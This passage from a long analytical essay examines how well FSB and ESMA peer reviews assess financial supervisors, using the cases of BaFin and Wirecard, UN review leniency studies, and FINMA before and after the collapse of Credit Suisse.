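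The team also considered how BaFin decides to intervene. In December 2013 BaFin had adopted a "ladder of actions", a list of increasingly severe measures for banks with problems. The team recommended clearer triggers for moving up the ladder, which it thought might reduce delays and make supervisors more willing to act. This recommendation implies a criticism of BaFin's conduct, or at least a suspicion about it. However, the report describes no case in which BaFin waited too long, so a reader cannot tell whether delay was common or the team was giving general advice. The ladder was also only weeks old when the team's information ended, so there was little record of its use.

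The second review, which the FSB published on 29 July 2020, covered macroprudential policy again, as well as risks from investment funds and other non-banks. Its four recommendations concerned data on housing loans, public communication, limits on mortgage borrowing and the tools that funds use when many investors want their money back.

Five weeks earlier, on 22 June, the German payments company Wirecard had announced that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. Wirecard belonged to the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, and it soon filed for insolvency. The FSB report does not mention Wirecard, because the supervision of company accounts was outside the review's scope and the team's information ended in May. But anyone who read the report that summer to find out how well BaFin worked would have learned that it cooperated better with other authorities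 and held more meetings with fund managers than before.

### The Wirecard review

On 25 June 2020 the European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU body that coordinates national securities regulators, to establish the facts of Wirecard's collapse and of the German supervisory response. ESMA examined the case that autumn using a new fast-track peer review, which can focus on one country and one issue. According to ESMA, this was its first peer review to look at a single company.

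At the time, Germany divided the supervision of company accounts between the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), an independent body, and BaFin. FREP examined the accounts first. BaFin could request an examination, take one over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, and order measures. The reviewers judged the work of both from January 2015 to August 2020 against ESMA's own guidelines.

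Their methods began much like the FSB's. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) explains that a team of national experts and ESMA staff sent questionnaires to BaFin and FREP, asked further questions and held its visits by video because of the pandemic. It also contacted academics and the German body that oversees auditors. Unlike in the FSB's reviews, the questions concerned one company, and BaFin and FREP shared documents on it. The team reconstructed which accounts FREP had selected, what it had checked, how it had documented the work and what it had done when the press made allegations. An annex contains a detailed timeline of the case.

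The report arrived on 3 November, little more than four months after the Commission's request. It is 189 pages long, according to *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case* (2020), an article by the British accountancy body ICAEW. An FSB country report should be about 15 pages long, excluding annexes.

On capacity, ESMA gave both German bodies full marks. Their resources were adequate, their staff highly skilled, and they had assigned enough people to Wirecard. A review that stopped there would have been reassuring. The serious findings on BaFin concerned its conduct:

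- It reported to the finance ministry on Wirecard so often and in such detail, sometimes before taking action, that the risk of political influence increased. The team found no concrete evidence that the ministry had actually interfered.
- Some members of its market abuse team, who gathered information on listed companies, had traded in securities related to Wirecard. BaFin lacked information on its employees' shareholdings.
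- From 2016 to 2018 it did not ask FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts, despite allegations in the media. It made such requests in 2019 and 2020.
- Its accounting specialists were unaware of relevant press articles, in some cases even after the articles had caused a sharp fall in the share price. Other BaFin teams knew of a complaint that should have raised suspicions about the accounts, but did not pass it on.

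ESMA graded BaFin as "partially" meeting expectations on independence, a grade it reserves for severe deficiencies that leave some material risks unaddressed. FREP did worse overall. It checked the 2014 accounts with too little scepticism and did not look thoroughly enough into allegations that emerged during the examination.

The reviewers also found legal obstacles. Secrecy rules had at times prevented BaFin and FREP from exchanging information efficiently, a problem ESMA had already reported in a 2017 peer review. BaFin also had no power to make a company reissue faulty accounts. Such obstacles are visible in the law before anything goes wrong, and an FSB team could have found them if its topic had included company accounts. The team would have found it much harder to learn from a questionnaire that one BaFin department had not told another about a complaint.

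| | FSB, 2014 | FSB, 2020 | ESMA, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Macroprudential policy; supervision of banks and insurers | Macroprudential policy; risks from non-banks | Supervision of Wirecard's accounts |
| Main evidence | Questionnaire, dialogue with authorities | Questionnaire, dialogue with authorities | Questionnaires, video visits, documents on the case |
| Deepest level examined | Capacity | Capacity | Conduct in one case |
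| Outcome | Six recommendations | Four recommendations | Grades on six guidelines, plus recommendations |

The 2014 team did warn that supervisors who rely on outside auditors must be able to judge whether the auditors' work is good enough. Six years later ESMA found that BaFin had not had enough information to judge FREP's work on Wirecard, and recommended that BaFin stop relying solely on FREP to follow the press. The 2014 warning concerned bank loans and a different part of BaFin, so it doesn't count as a prediction. Still, a capacity review can identify a dependence on others that becomes dangerous in a particular case.

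The comparison is also unfairly favourable to ESMA, whose reviewers knew which company to examine because it had already collapsed. An FSB team in an ordinary year would have to choose among thousands of firms. The ESMA reviewers recognised the risk of hindsight bias and challenged one another on it.

ESMA's reviewers also did not look at files on other companies, so they made few recommendations on how to examine accounts. They could not say whether Wirecard was an exception or whether BaFin and FREP treated other companies the same way. They accepted without legal analysis the two bodies' view that German law set a high threshold for alerting prosecutors. They covered only financial reporting, although they acknowledged that short-selling, auditing and market abuse might also be relevant. In *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*, the German MEP Sven Giegold (2020) criticised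 the analytical framework of ESMA's peer reviews as narrow.

In ordinary years, reviewers would do better to draw a small random sample of closed cases and read each file in full. Even five cases would show whether a supervisor follows its own procedures. This would take more time than FSB teams now have, and the authorities would have to settle the question of consent beforehand.

### Signs of thin evidence

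The FSB requires its reports to refer to all the sources used, so a reader can check much of this from the published text. Thin evidence is not always a fault, since a review of whether a law exists needs little more than the law. It becomes a problem when the conclusions are about how well supervision works. The following signs are worth looking for:

- **The foreword mentions only a questionnaire and dialogue with the authorities.** Both German reports fit this description. If a team met firms or read case files, it has every reason to mention it.
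- **Important statements begin with "the authorities note" or "the authorities indicate", and nothing follows.** A careful team tests them. In 2014 the German authorities told the FSB that they normally learned of major bank acquisitions in good time. The team replied that no formal rule required banks to share their plans, so supervisors might still hear too late.
- **The report counts activities without describing their results.** BaFin's visits to fund managers rose from 56 in 2016 to 100 in 2018, but the FSB team added that most were regular meetings and not inspections. Without that remark the figure would have looked much better than it was. The 330 bank inspections in the earlier report have no comparable explanation of what the inspectors found.
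- **No case appears, even anonymously.** An account of a supervisor's conduct needs dates, decisions and a sequence of events. A report on timely intervention that contains no intervention is about procedures.
- **The recommendations ask only for new frameworks, strategies, tools or data.** These are the remedies that a team can propose after reading documents. Someone who has seen a complaint go to the wrong department will recommend something more specific.
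- **The authors do not state what they left unexamined.** ESMA's admission that it had read no other companies' files makes its report more trustworthy, because the reader knows where the findings end.

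## How the text is agreed and published

The authorities under review, the standards committee and the Plenary can all change the wording of a review team's draft before it is published, even when the team has good evidence. The table shows how a critical finding moves through the procedure in the FSB Handbook.

| Step | How the finding can lose force | What the public can see of it |
|---|---|---|
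| Secretariat and team write the draft | They leave the finding out, or word it mildly because they expect objections | Nothing |
| Authorities comment | The team accepts an objection and changes the text | Nothing; a reply appears only if the disagreement remains |
| Standards committee debates | Other members argue for gentler wording | Nothing |
| Secretariat revises | It writes a compromise | Nothing |
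| Plenary approves | Members agree on further changes or delete market-sensitive information | Nothing, since no rule requires a note that text is missing |
| FSB issues a press release | The summary passes over the finding | The omission, if a reader compares the release with the report |

Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The same steps let people correct mistakes or clarify vague sentences, and outsiders cannot see those improvements either.

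### The authorities' right to comment

The experts send the Secretariat passages on their own subjects. The report has to describe progress, identify delays and end with recommendations in order of priority, with deadlines where possible. Where appropriate, it should also distinguish weaknesses caused by a lack of capacity or legal powers from those caused by unwillingness. Authorities are likely to contest this point more than any other, because they can cite a staff shortage when asking for a bigger budget, but a finding of unwillingness would put them at fault.

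The authorities see the draft before the standards committee does. They may correct factual errors and comment on the analysis, but their comments should be short and deal mainly with major differences of opinion. In a thematic review, all participating jurisdictions can check the facts, and those specifically mentioned in the draft can also respond to the analysis.

The right to correct facts is necessary, since a single wrong figure gives an authority an excuse to dismiss the whole report. But facts and judgements are hard to separate. Suppose a draft states that a supervisor learned in March that a bank was short of capital and did nothing until November. The authorities reply that they wrote to the bank in June, and the team has to include the letter. The authorities then argue that "acted gradually" would be fairer and more accurate than "did nothing". Each change is defensible, but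 by the end the report may only recommend clearer procedures for intervention, without mentioning the eight-month delay.

Readers cannot tell from the published text whether the FSB's 2014 advice to BaFin on clearer triggers for intervention was all the review team had to say or a softened version of a sharper criticism.

If the team keeps a finding that the authorities reject, the authorities can state their disagreement in the report. A stated disagreement is a good sign because it shows that the team did not give way on that point. A report without one is harder to interpret.

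### What consensus means

Members of the standards committee receive the draft, about 15 pages plus annexes, at least two weeks before they discuss it. That gives them enough time to read it, but not to check the evidence. They can also send comments in advance.

The country under review attends even if it has no seat on the committee, and may bring a larger delegation than usual. Before the discussion starts, it comments on the report and explains how it intends to respond to the recommendations. Its delegates therefore know the case better than anyone else in the room except the review team, and they have the greatest interest in a mild outcome.

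After the debate, the Secretariat revises the report to reflect the committee's consensus and circulates it again with the authorities' responses. Once the committee approves it, the report goes to the Plenary, where all members can comment and agree on further revisions.

Both bodies decide by consensus. Under the Handbook, members must consider all views and look for compromises, but no single jurisdiction can block a decision that a clear majority supports. Those who still disagree "do not stand in the way of a decision". This also applies to the country under review, so it cannot veto its own report. The Handbook does not define a clear majority in numbers or require that country to abstain.

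Under this rule, a government cannot stop a report from being published, but it can still influence the wording. Members are supposed to seek a compromise before they override anyone, and most committee chairs will change an adjective if that wins over the last objector.

The rules for publishing dissent are also one-sided. The Handbook lets the jurisdiction under review state its views separately in the report, but gives no comparable right to a team member or another country that considers the report too lenient. Readers may therefore not learn that a reviewer found a criticism too weak. Allowing team members to add a short signed note would correct this imbalance with few drawbacks.

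### What may be deleted

Before publication, the country under review may ask for the deletion of highly market-sensitive information. The FSB's examples are information on vulnerabilities in a banking system and confidential commercial or supervisory material. Information that is already public must stay in, and so must politically sensitive information unless it is also highly market-sensitive. The FSB allows no other deletions at this stage. The standards committee defines the criteria for deletion, its chair makes a recommendation, and the Plenary rules on the request when it approves the report.

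The rule guards against bank runs, but a finance minister cannot use it to remove a passage that is merely embarrassing. If a team finds that a ministry pressured the supervisor, the Plenary should leave that finding in the report.

In practice, political and market sensitivity overlap. A statement that a supervisor has tolerated thin capital at the country's largest banks will embarrass the government and may also frighten depositors. The most serious findings are therefore the most likely to qualify for deletion, and whether they are published depends largely on the committee's criteria and its chair's judgement.

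The rule also covers only deletions from a finished report, not what the authorities can negotiate out of earlier drafts. An official who wants to remove an embarrassing sentence would do better to question its accuracy or balance while the team is still drafting than to ask the Plenary to delete it.

The FSB could at least disclose that text has been deleted. A note in the report might alarm investors, who would wonder which bank the deletion concerned. An annual count of deletions across all reviews would avoid that problem.

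The FSB publishes the report on its website immediately after approval, with a press release summarising the main findings and recommendations. The chair of the standards committee also sends country reports to the IMF. Many readers will see only the press release, so its wording matters too. Members of the working group on foreign bribery at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also review one another, and one delegate has said that they sometimes spend more time negotiating the press text than the report.

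### Reports without grades

The Handbook's ban on grades avoids duplicating the work of the IMF and the World Bank. It also avoids a practical problem, because a grade has to mean the same thing in every country, and small teams that change from one review to the next would struggle to ensure that.

The drawback is that readers cannot easily compare countries. The 2025 reports on cyber resilience in Spain and the Netherlands allow readers to compare recommendations, but contain no common measure of how well prepared the two countries are. Counting recommendations is a poor substitute, because a team can combine several demands in one recommendation, and a minor suggestion counts as much as an urgent one. Legislators and journalists, who are unlikely to read a separate report on each of 25 jurisdictions, have no simple result to use.

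Grades are also harder to soften gradually. Drafters can change "weak" to "uneven" and then to "still developing" without any one change standing out, but a grade can only improve by a whole step, which someone has to justify against the criteria.

The FSB's 2026 review of public backstop funding, the exception to the ban, shows how grades affect publicity. The one-line summary of Wood's interview mentions the failing grade for China and the EU but no recommendation. A grade can bring a finding to people who never read the report, although they will not learn the reasons for it. Grades also give governments more to dispute, especially in review systems that attach sanctions to poor marks. Grades would make the results easier to compare, but governments would still bargain over them.

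### Whether peers criticise one another honestly

Researchers cannot measure how much FSB members soften draft reviews without seeing the drafts. The best data come from the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, in which member states have reviewed one another's human rights records since 2008. The government under review presents a report on itself, and other governments then share 140 minutes to comment and make recommendations. The reviewed government must publicly declare which recommendations it supports.

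Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 of these recommendations, from the reviews of all 192 countries in the first cycle and 112 in the second. They sorted the recommendations into three levels of severity, using codes that the non-profit UPR Info had assigned. The mildest contain praise or ask for very little, and governments accepted 96 per cent of them. Those in the middle level ask for action in general terms, and governments accepted 84 per cent. The most severe demand a change in behaviour, and governments accepted only 56 per cent.

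The researchers then tested whether friendly governments treat one another differently. They used four measures of friendship: similar voting in the UN General Assembly, a formal military alliance, arms sales and development aid. Because friendly governments might also be more likely to speak, their statistical model first estimated whether a state would take part in a review, then how severe its recommendations would be. They also controlled for differences in human rights records, whether the two countries shared a region, and stable characteristics of each country.

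Countries were slightly gentler with their friends. An increase of one standard deviation in voting similarity, a typical difference between pairs of countries, lowered average severity by 0.13 on the three-point scale, equivalent to making 13 in every 100 recommendations one level milder. For military allies the difference was 0.04. Donors were also milder towards countries that received a large share of their aid. Military allies still made 1,454 recommendations of the most severe kind in the data.

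Individual reviews can look much worse than these averages. More than 50 of the 64 states that spoke in Tunisia's 2008 review used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy. Less than three years later, a popular uprising drove out Tunisia's authoritarian president.

Governments were more likely to accept criticism from friends. For recommendations on the same broad issue and at the same level of severity, an increase of one standard deviation in voting similarity raised the chance of acceptance by six percentage points. Among the most severe recommendations, the difference was eight points. Recommendations from a country's arms suppliers were also more likely to be accepted. Those from formal military allies appeared to have a small advantage, but it disappeared after voting similarity was taken into account. The results for aid were inconsistent.

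Terman and Voeten explain the pattern by what the critic risks. A government expects attacks from its rivals and can dismiss them as hostile. A friend who criticises risks a useful relationship, so the government concludes that the friend is serious and may accept the advice to protect the relationship. Terman later extended the argument in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, finding that friends are the most effective critics but are often reluctant to criticise, while adversaries condemn readily and often provoke a counterproductive response.

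Another explanation is that friends ask for things the government was already prepared to do. The 2017 study distinguished only eight broad issues and three levels of severity, so it could miss friends choosing easier requests within a category. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) supports this suspicion with data from the same UN review. It found that when states review adversaries, they tend to raise issues that threaten the government's power and legitimacy, and that they tend to raise safer subjects with friends. A friendly bank supervisor might recommend better data on housing loans and never ask why a minister telephoned about a particular bank. Such leniency would be hard to detect even in a sternly worded report.

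In the UN review, states with lower scores on women's economic and political rights receive more recommendations on women's issues, regardless of region, according to *State human rights performance and recommendations under the universal periodic review* (2019). This shows that peers notice where the problems are, but not that their criticism is as severe as the problems deserve. Carraro, Conzelmann and Vanhoonacker-Kormoss (2017), in *A double-edged sword*, concluded that the review puts pressure on states, although participants often see it as unfair to certain groups of states.

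Governments also do not always carry out the recommendations they accept, and Terman and Voeten do not claim to show any effect on human rights. They cite a count by UPR Info in which governments had at least partly implemented 48 per cent of accepted recommendations after two and a half years, compared with 19 per cent of those they had not accepted. Part of that gap probably exists because governments accept what they already intend to do.

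### What carries over to financial supervisors

Terman and Voeten suggest that other peer reviews may show similar patterns, but they did not test this. Their basic argument seems to apply to the FSB, whose members also need one another's cooperation. FSB members form a much smaller group than the UN membership and meet far more often, which may strengthen the pressure to be considerate.

States that were reviewed in the same year as the state they commented on were more likely to speak, but they were no more lenient. Because the UN sets the order of reviews by lot, this is fairly good evidence against the idea that reviewers go easy on others because their own turn is near. Lasting ties between authorities are therefore the more plausible source of leniency.

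The two systems differ too much in other ways for lessons from the UN to transfer directly. At the UN, each state speaks in its own name, so everyone can see when a friend has criticised a friend. An FSB report is issued in the name of the whole membership. This protects individual critics, who can be blunter when outsiders don't know who insisted on a finding. But it also hides the fact that a criticism came from a friend, which is what makes it effective on Terman and Voeten's theory. The officials in the committee room know who made the criticism, but their ministers and parliaments at home may not.

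A lone critic also has more influence on the public record at the UN than in the FSB. If one government out of 64 makes a recommendation about torture, it appears in the published outcome, whereas a lone critic in the FSB has to persuade the other members first. The FSB's method filters out hostile or careless accusations, but it can also filter out a correct observation that only one member was willing to make.

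Financial supervision is more technical than human rights, and supervisors' shared professional training may make criticism less personal, but it would be unwise to rely on this. A comparison of five intergovernmental peer reviews, based on a survey and interviews with participants, found that neither the policy area nor the participants' expertise explained how much pressure a review exerted. Institutional features and the participants' acceptance of such pressure explained it better. If that holds for the FSB, its rules and habits matter more than its members' expertise.

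### Two views of closed discussion

The Handbook describes "open and frank dialogue" among peers as a main source of a review's value, and there is a good case for holding that dialogue in private. Officials admit problems more readily if the press will not report the admission. Critics can also ask blunt questions without causing a diplomatic incident. The OECD's working group on foreign bribery also meets in private, in the hope that delegates will speak openly.

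Critics can reply that privacy is just as useful to officials who want to protect one another. Officials can do this without any explicit agreement, by letting each other's weak answers pass. A frank meeting and a merely polite one can end in similar reports, so the public has to trust that the meeting was frank.

Both effects are real, and the UN evidence gives little reason to think that open meetings would remove the second, since those who praised Tunisia did so on the record. If the standards committee met in public, its members would probably settle the difficult points beforehand and exchange courtesies in the meeting.

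Keeping the debate closed and releasing the record later would be more useful. The FSB could publish the team's first draft and the authorities' comments after, say, ten years, once most market-sensitive details no longer mattered. Reviewers would know that someone would eventually compare the draft with the final report. Some might write more cautiously as a result, but a team that had removed a well-supported finding would have to expect questions about it. For now, outsiders can only compare a published report with what later came to light about the same supervisor, as they can for Switzerland since Credit Suisse collapsed.

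## How candid the findings are: Switzerland before and after Credit Suisse

The FSB published its first review of Switzerland in January 2012 and its second in February 2024. Credit Suisse, one of the two largest Swiss banks, collapsed in March 2023. Both reports deal with the same supervisor, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), so a reader can check whether the FSB named FINMA's weaknesses, said who was responsible for them and stated plainly what had to change. The second team had the benefit of hindsight, and several other investigators had already published accounts of the collapse.

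### The warnings of 2012

Switzerland had already rescued one big bank in 2008, when the Swiss National Bank, its central bank, created a fund to take up to $60 billion of hard-to-sell assets from UBS, and the government provided 6 billion francs of capital. FINMA took up its full powers in January 2009. For the FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2012), six experts led by an official from Canada's finance department examined what the country had done about the IMF's 2006–07 advice on banks, insurers and pension funds.

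The review team found much to praise, above all the new "too big to fail" rules for banks whose collapse would do so much damage that a government would feel forced to save them. The Swiss rules required more capital than any international standard. But the team added that tough regulation could not replace thorough supervision, and it was blunt on one subject.

In Switzerland, private audit firms carry out much of the inspection work that supervisors do elsewhere, and each bank hires and pays its own firm. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had almost 400 staff in 2012 and outsourced work equivalent to about 800 full-time jobs. The FSB review team called outsourcing "generally a poor substitute" for a supervisor's own work, and judged FINMA's own share to be "low and well below peer supervisors" of global banks. It recommended that FINMA define the auditors' task, select and pay the firm, and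 recover the cost from the bank. It also recommended that FINMA avoid using the firm that audited the bank's annual accounts. The team thus specified what was wrong, how Switzerland compared with others and who had to act.

The team was gentler on other points. FINMA could not fine a bank, although the IMF had recommended such a power before FINMA existed. FINMA thought that confiscating illegal profits and removing executives could work better. The team answered that fines would let FINMA respond to moderately serious offences, and that full compliance with the international principles for bank supervision required them. The team argued this well, but in the executive summary it wrote only that progress "would be desirable". FINMA was prepared to hire more people if the law gave it more duties. The team replied that two banks of this size might need closer supervision even if the law stayed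 the same.

The team also warned that the law required FINMA to consider the competitiveness of the Swiss financial centre, but did not settle what should happen when this conflicted with safety. The government planned capital "rebates" for banks that made themselves easier to wind down, and the team wanted these kept small because FINMA would find it hard to judge whether a global bank could be wound down in practice.

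The passage on hedge funds looks worse in hindsight. FINMA had assessed how the two big banks handled their business with these funds, including the margin (collateral) they required. The team reported that the results were satisfactory overall and presented no check of its own.

The public heard mostly the praise. The Swiss government's press release on the day of publication, *Financial Stability Board appreciates Swiss financial market regulation* (2012), mentioned the criticism of external auditors but left out the fines and the rebates. It also included the FSB's comments on FINMA's progress with resources, but not the advice to keep hiring.

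### How Credit Suisse failed

Credit Suisse lost heavily in 2021 when its client Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed. Investigations found significant weaknesses in the bank's risk management, including its margining. The first FSB review had taken place nine years earlier, so the bank's controls may have deteriorated after it. FINMA ordered the bank to hold extra capital and opened enforcement proceedings, but it didn't conclude the Archegos case until July 2023, four months after Credit Suisse's collapse.

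In October 2022 clients withdrew large sums from Credit Suisse, but the bank could still cover them. When clients withdrew large sums again in March 2023, its available cash and the collateral it had prepared for central bank loans were not enough. The government issued an emergency ordinance on 16 March so that the central bank could lend more, and three days later the authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. FINMA had a resolution plan ready, but the authorities did not use it.

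Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements throughout. In the weeks up to 14 March, its liquidity coverage ratio, which compares liquid assets with the outflows expected in a month of stress, averaged about 153 per cent, against a minimum of 100. A reviewer who checked only whether Switzerland had the agreed rules and the bank complied with them would have found little to report until the final days.

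### The review of 2024

The FSB had settled the scope of the second review before the merger, and according to the foreword Switzerland had volunteered for a review in 2022–23, so the collapse did not prompt the review. It examined how Switzerland had implemented the too-big-to-fail reforms on capital, supervision and resolution for its global banks.

Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority chaired the team for the FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2024). The other five members came from the central banks of Australia, Italy and England, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks in the euro area. American, British and EU authorities also sit in the groups where FINMA prepares for a crisis at a global Swiss bank. The team could therefore draw on unusual knowledge, but some of its members came from jurisdictions that had helped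 prepare for the crisis they were reviewing.

The team worked from the usual questionnaires and dialogue, supplemented by published reports. The review drew on the crisis but did not recount it in detail, because others had already done so. It therefore left out why the authorities had not used the resolution plan, which was the most awkward question. The Swiss financial news site finews.ch recalled that the FSB had concluded in October 2023 that resolution would also have worked. The 2024 report notes only that the plan was ready to be executed, "if so decided".

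Within these limits, the team produced specific findings:

- FINMA had the equivalent of 18.5 full-time staff directly supervising the two global banks, and 63 including specialists, enforcement and resolution staff. The merged bank, with exposures of about twice Swiss GDP, might need more people than the two had needed separately.
- Auditors might hesitate to tell FINMA about a serious weakness, for fear of losing the bank's business.
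- FINMA's main explicit powers of intervention became available only when a bank was already about to fail.
- FINMA could approve a recovery plan, in which a bank sets out how it would restore its own finances, but could not reject it or demand changes. Three full-time posts dealt with such plans.

The passage on recovery plans comes closest to describing FINMA's conduct. In 2022 FINMA sent Credit Suisse several written reminders to review its crisis preparations. The bank never activated its recovery plan, and FINMA never told it to. The report does not assess how much of this was due to the missing powers, or how much more FINMA could have done with the powers it had.

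Elsewhere the criticism is harder to find. The main text reports FINMA's view at the end of 2022 that both banks met its requirements for an orderly wind-down and faced no major obstacles. Only a footnote adds that a Swiss expert group later found Credit Suisse's preparations for emergency borrowing inadequate. The team also noted that FINMA and the central bank had never rehearsed emergency lending together, although the IMF had advised them to in 2019. It then repeated, without comment, the authorities' statement that there had been "no frictions" when they lent to Credit Suisse.

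The report's general tone is encouraging. In its press release, the FSB credited the Swiss authorities with "important strides" before saying that "additional steps can be taken". The press release came out less than a year after Credit Suisse, one of the two banks in question, needed a state-backed rescue. The report contains no separate statement of disagreement by the Swiss authorities. FINMA did not immediately respond when Jones, a journalist, asked for comment.

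### What the FSB found early, late or not at all

Independent accounts provide a check on both reviews. The IMF examined Switzerland in 2007, 2014, 2019 and, in a shorter consultation, 2023. In June 2023 the Swiss parliament also set up its own inquiry, with rights of access to officials and files that no FSB team has. According to a summary by the Swiss government, the inquiry concluded in December 2024 that the authorities had averted a global financial crisis. The Swiss Times' *Federal Council does not agree with all PUK recommendations* (2024) reports that the inquiry also criticised them, finding that Switzerland had not developed its too-big-to-fail rules far enough. The Federal Council, Switzerland's executive, rejected this criticism as too narrow. Ten months before the inquiry concluded, the FSB had described the same rules in far milder terms.

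| Weakness | FSB in 2012 | FSB in 2024 | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks hire and pay their auditors | Clear demand that FINMA do so | FINMA should consider it | The IMF still saw too little progress in 2023 |
| No power to fine | Progress "would be desirable" | In the text, but not in the recommendations | The IMF had asked for it by 2007 |
| No clear system for intervening early | Not raised | Recommended | The IMF raised it in 2019 |
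| Senior managers hard to hold to account | Not raised | Recommended | The IMF raised it in 2019 |
| Weak recovery planning | Not raised | Recommended | The IMF asked for more work and staff in 2019 |
| FINMA's independence and governance | Conflict with competitiveness unresolved | No recommendation | The IMF saw slow progress in 2023 |
| Capital relief for the big banks | Warning about rebates | No recommendation | The inquiry criticised relief for Credit Suisse |

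The FSB did best on the auditors. The IMF had earlier asked for better oversight of audit firms and perhaps their rotation (the 2012 report reproduces this advice in an annex). The FSB went further and demanded that FINMA select and pay them. Little seems to have changed afterwards. The 2012 figures imply that outsiders did about two-thirds of the total work (800 of 1,200 jobs), and in 2019 the IMF put the auditors' share of bank supervision at about two-thirds, though the two measures are not identical.

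The FSB softened this demand in 2024, even though 12 years had passed and a bank had failed. It asked FINMA to revise its use of audit firms, "including by considering measures" such as paying them directly. It no longer asked for a separate firm, although its report mentions that a bank may still use its regular auditor for both tasks.

The 2024 review also leaves fines out of its recommendation on new powers, although it notes twice that FINMA cannot impose them and that FINMA's powers are weaker than those of its peers. The second team accepted that safety came before competitiveness because "discussions with the authorities" suggested it.

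Most of the findings that were new to the FSB in 2024 had already appeared elsewhere. The IMF had raised early intervention, recovery planning and the accountability of managers five years earlier. When the FSB recommended a senior managers regime, under which each top banker answers for a defined area, FINMA was already working on a proposal for one.

The 2024 review's most important omission concerns capital. It summarised the first review but left out its warning about capital rebates for banks that made themselves easier to wind down. By 2022 both big banks had received the maximum rebate. These rebates applied to a different layer of capital from those planned in 2012, but they followed the same idea. Credit Suisse's parent company had also benefited from a "regulatory filter", which made its capital ratio look stronger. The parliamentary inquiry criticised FINMA for granting this relief.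 The FSB acknowledged that the filter may have made investors doubt the bank's figures, and asked for transparency in future, but none of its ten recommendations deals with capital.

### A method for coding recommendations

Impressions of tone are easy to dispute, so it helps to count. The following method takes about an hour per report and requires no expertise in banking:

1. Copy the numbered recommendations from the executive summary.
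2. Mark the verb in the main clause. "Should" asks for action, while "should consider" can be satisfied by a meeting.
3. Write down who has to act. "The authorities" does not count as a named body, since it may mean the supervisor, the central bank or the ministry. A body that would merely receive staff or powers does not count either.
4. Write down any date. "Timely" is not a date.
5. Compare the wording with the same recommendations in the main text.

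Applied to the 2024 report, this gives the following result.

| No. | Subject | Main verb | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More resources for FINMA | Should | Nobody named | None |
| 2 | New supervisory powers | Should | Nobody named | None |
| 3 | External auditors | Should | FINMA | None |
| 4 | Recovery plans | Should | "The authorities" for powers; FINMA for staff and guidance | None |
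| 5 | Power to change a bank's structure | Should | "The authorities" | None |
| 6 | Published expectations and more testing | Should | FINMA | None |
| 7 | Criteria for when a bank is no longer viable | Should consider | Finance department, supported by FINMA | None |
| 8 | Permanent public backstop | Should | "The authorities" | None |
| 9 | Collateral for emergency loans | Should | "The authorities" | None |
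| 10 | Less stigma for emergency borrowers | Should | "The authorities" | None |

Judged by their main verbs, nine of the report's ten recommendations are firm ("should") and one is weak ("should consider"). But numbers 3 and 10 use "considering" later, for their most concrete measure, so a stricter count would be seven firm and three weak.

The recommendations are less clear about who is responsible for carrying them out. Three name the responsible body for the whole task, one names it for part of the task, four address only "the authorities" and two address nobody. The first recommendation says that FINMA's resources should increase, but not whether FINMA, the government or parliament is responsible for increasing them.

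None of the recommendations has a deadline, although under the FSB's own rules they should have one where possible. Some could easily have had one. For example, the FSB could have given FINMA a year to publish its expectations on winding down a bank. Deadlines are harder to set for new laws, which at least four of the ten recommendations require, because these depend on the Swiss parliament. Parliament is not an FSB member, and the recommendations don't mention it.

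In the comparison in step 5, the summary names the finance department as the body that should consider the criteria for viability, but the main text addresses the same recommendation to "the authorities". With the main text's wording, only two recommendations name the responsible body throughout, and two do so in part. Perhaps someone changed one version and forgot the other, but the published report does not show which came first. The difference matters to anyone who later wants to ask the department what it has done.

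Two people should code each report separately and discuss their differences, because with ten recommendations a single disagreement changes the result by ten percentage points. The method measures only wording, so it cannot detect a missing recommendation, such as one on capital, and a team would get credit for setting a firm deadline for something trivial. It works best for comparing reports, or successive drafts of the same report.

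### What Switzerland has done since

The Federal Council presented its own reform plans in April 2024, six weeks after the FSB review. By early December 2026 it had changed some rules on its own authority, but the main laws were still pending.

| Measure | Stage reached | Among the FSB's ten recommendations? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the ordinance on bank capital | Adopted in April 2026 | No |
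| More capital behind foreign subsidiaries | In parliament | No |
| Senior managers regime | Consultation closed in November 2026 | Yes |
| Wider powers for FINMA | Consultation closed in November 2026 | Mostly, but not fines |
| Stronger recovery and resolution planning | Consultation closed in November 2026 | Yes |
| Better access to central bank liquidity | Consultation closed in November 2026 | Yes |
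| Reform of FINMA's own governance | Dropped by the finance department | No |

The dispute over foreign subsidiaries has attracted the most attention. A parent bank owns shares in its foreign units, so it loses value when they do. Suppose the parent has funded a stake worth 100 francs with 50 francs of its own capital and 50 francs of debt. If the stake falls to 30 francs, the loss of 70 uses up the 50 francs of capital behind it and another 20 that the parent needs for its business at home. With 90 francs of capital behind the stake, the parent could absorb the whole loss.

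In 2025 the Federal Council called for full backing. On 23 September 2026 the Council of States, the upper chamber of parliament, voted 29 to 16 for 90 per cent, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). The responsible committee of the lower chamber backed the same figure on 24 November, finews.com's *Lex UBS* (2026) reported. Both outlets treated the votes as defeats for UBS. Bahar's *Too big to fail reforms* (2026) says the government wants the capital measures to correct a weakness that the Credit Suisse crisis revealed. The FSB had examined Swiss capital rules after that crisis and recommended no such correction.

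The proposals closest to the FSB's advice are in a second package, which the government sent out for consultation in August 2026. The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) lists the package's main subjects, including the senior managers regime, pay, FINMA's powers, crisis planning and liquidity. It does not list the FSB's oldest complaint, about who hires and pays the auditors, as a separate subject.

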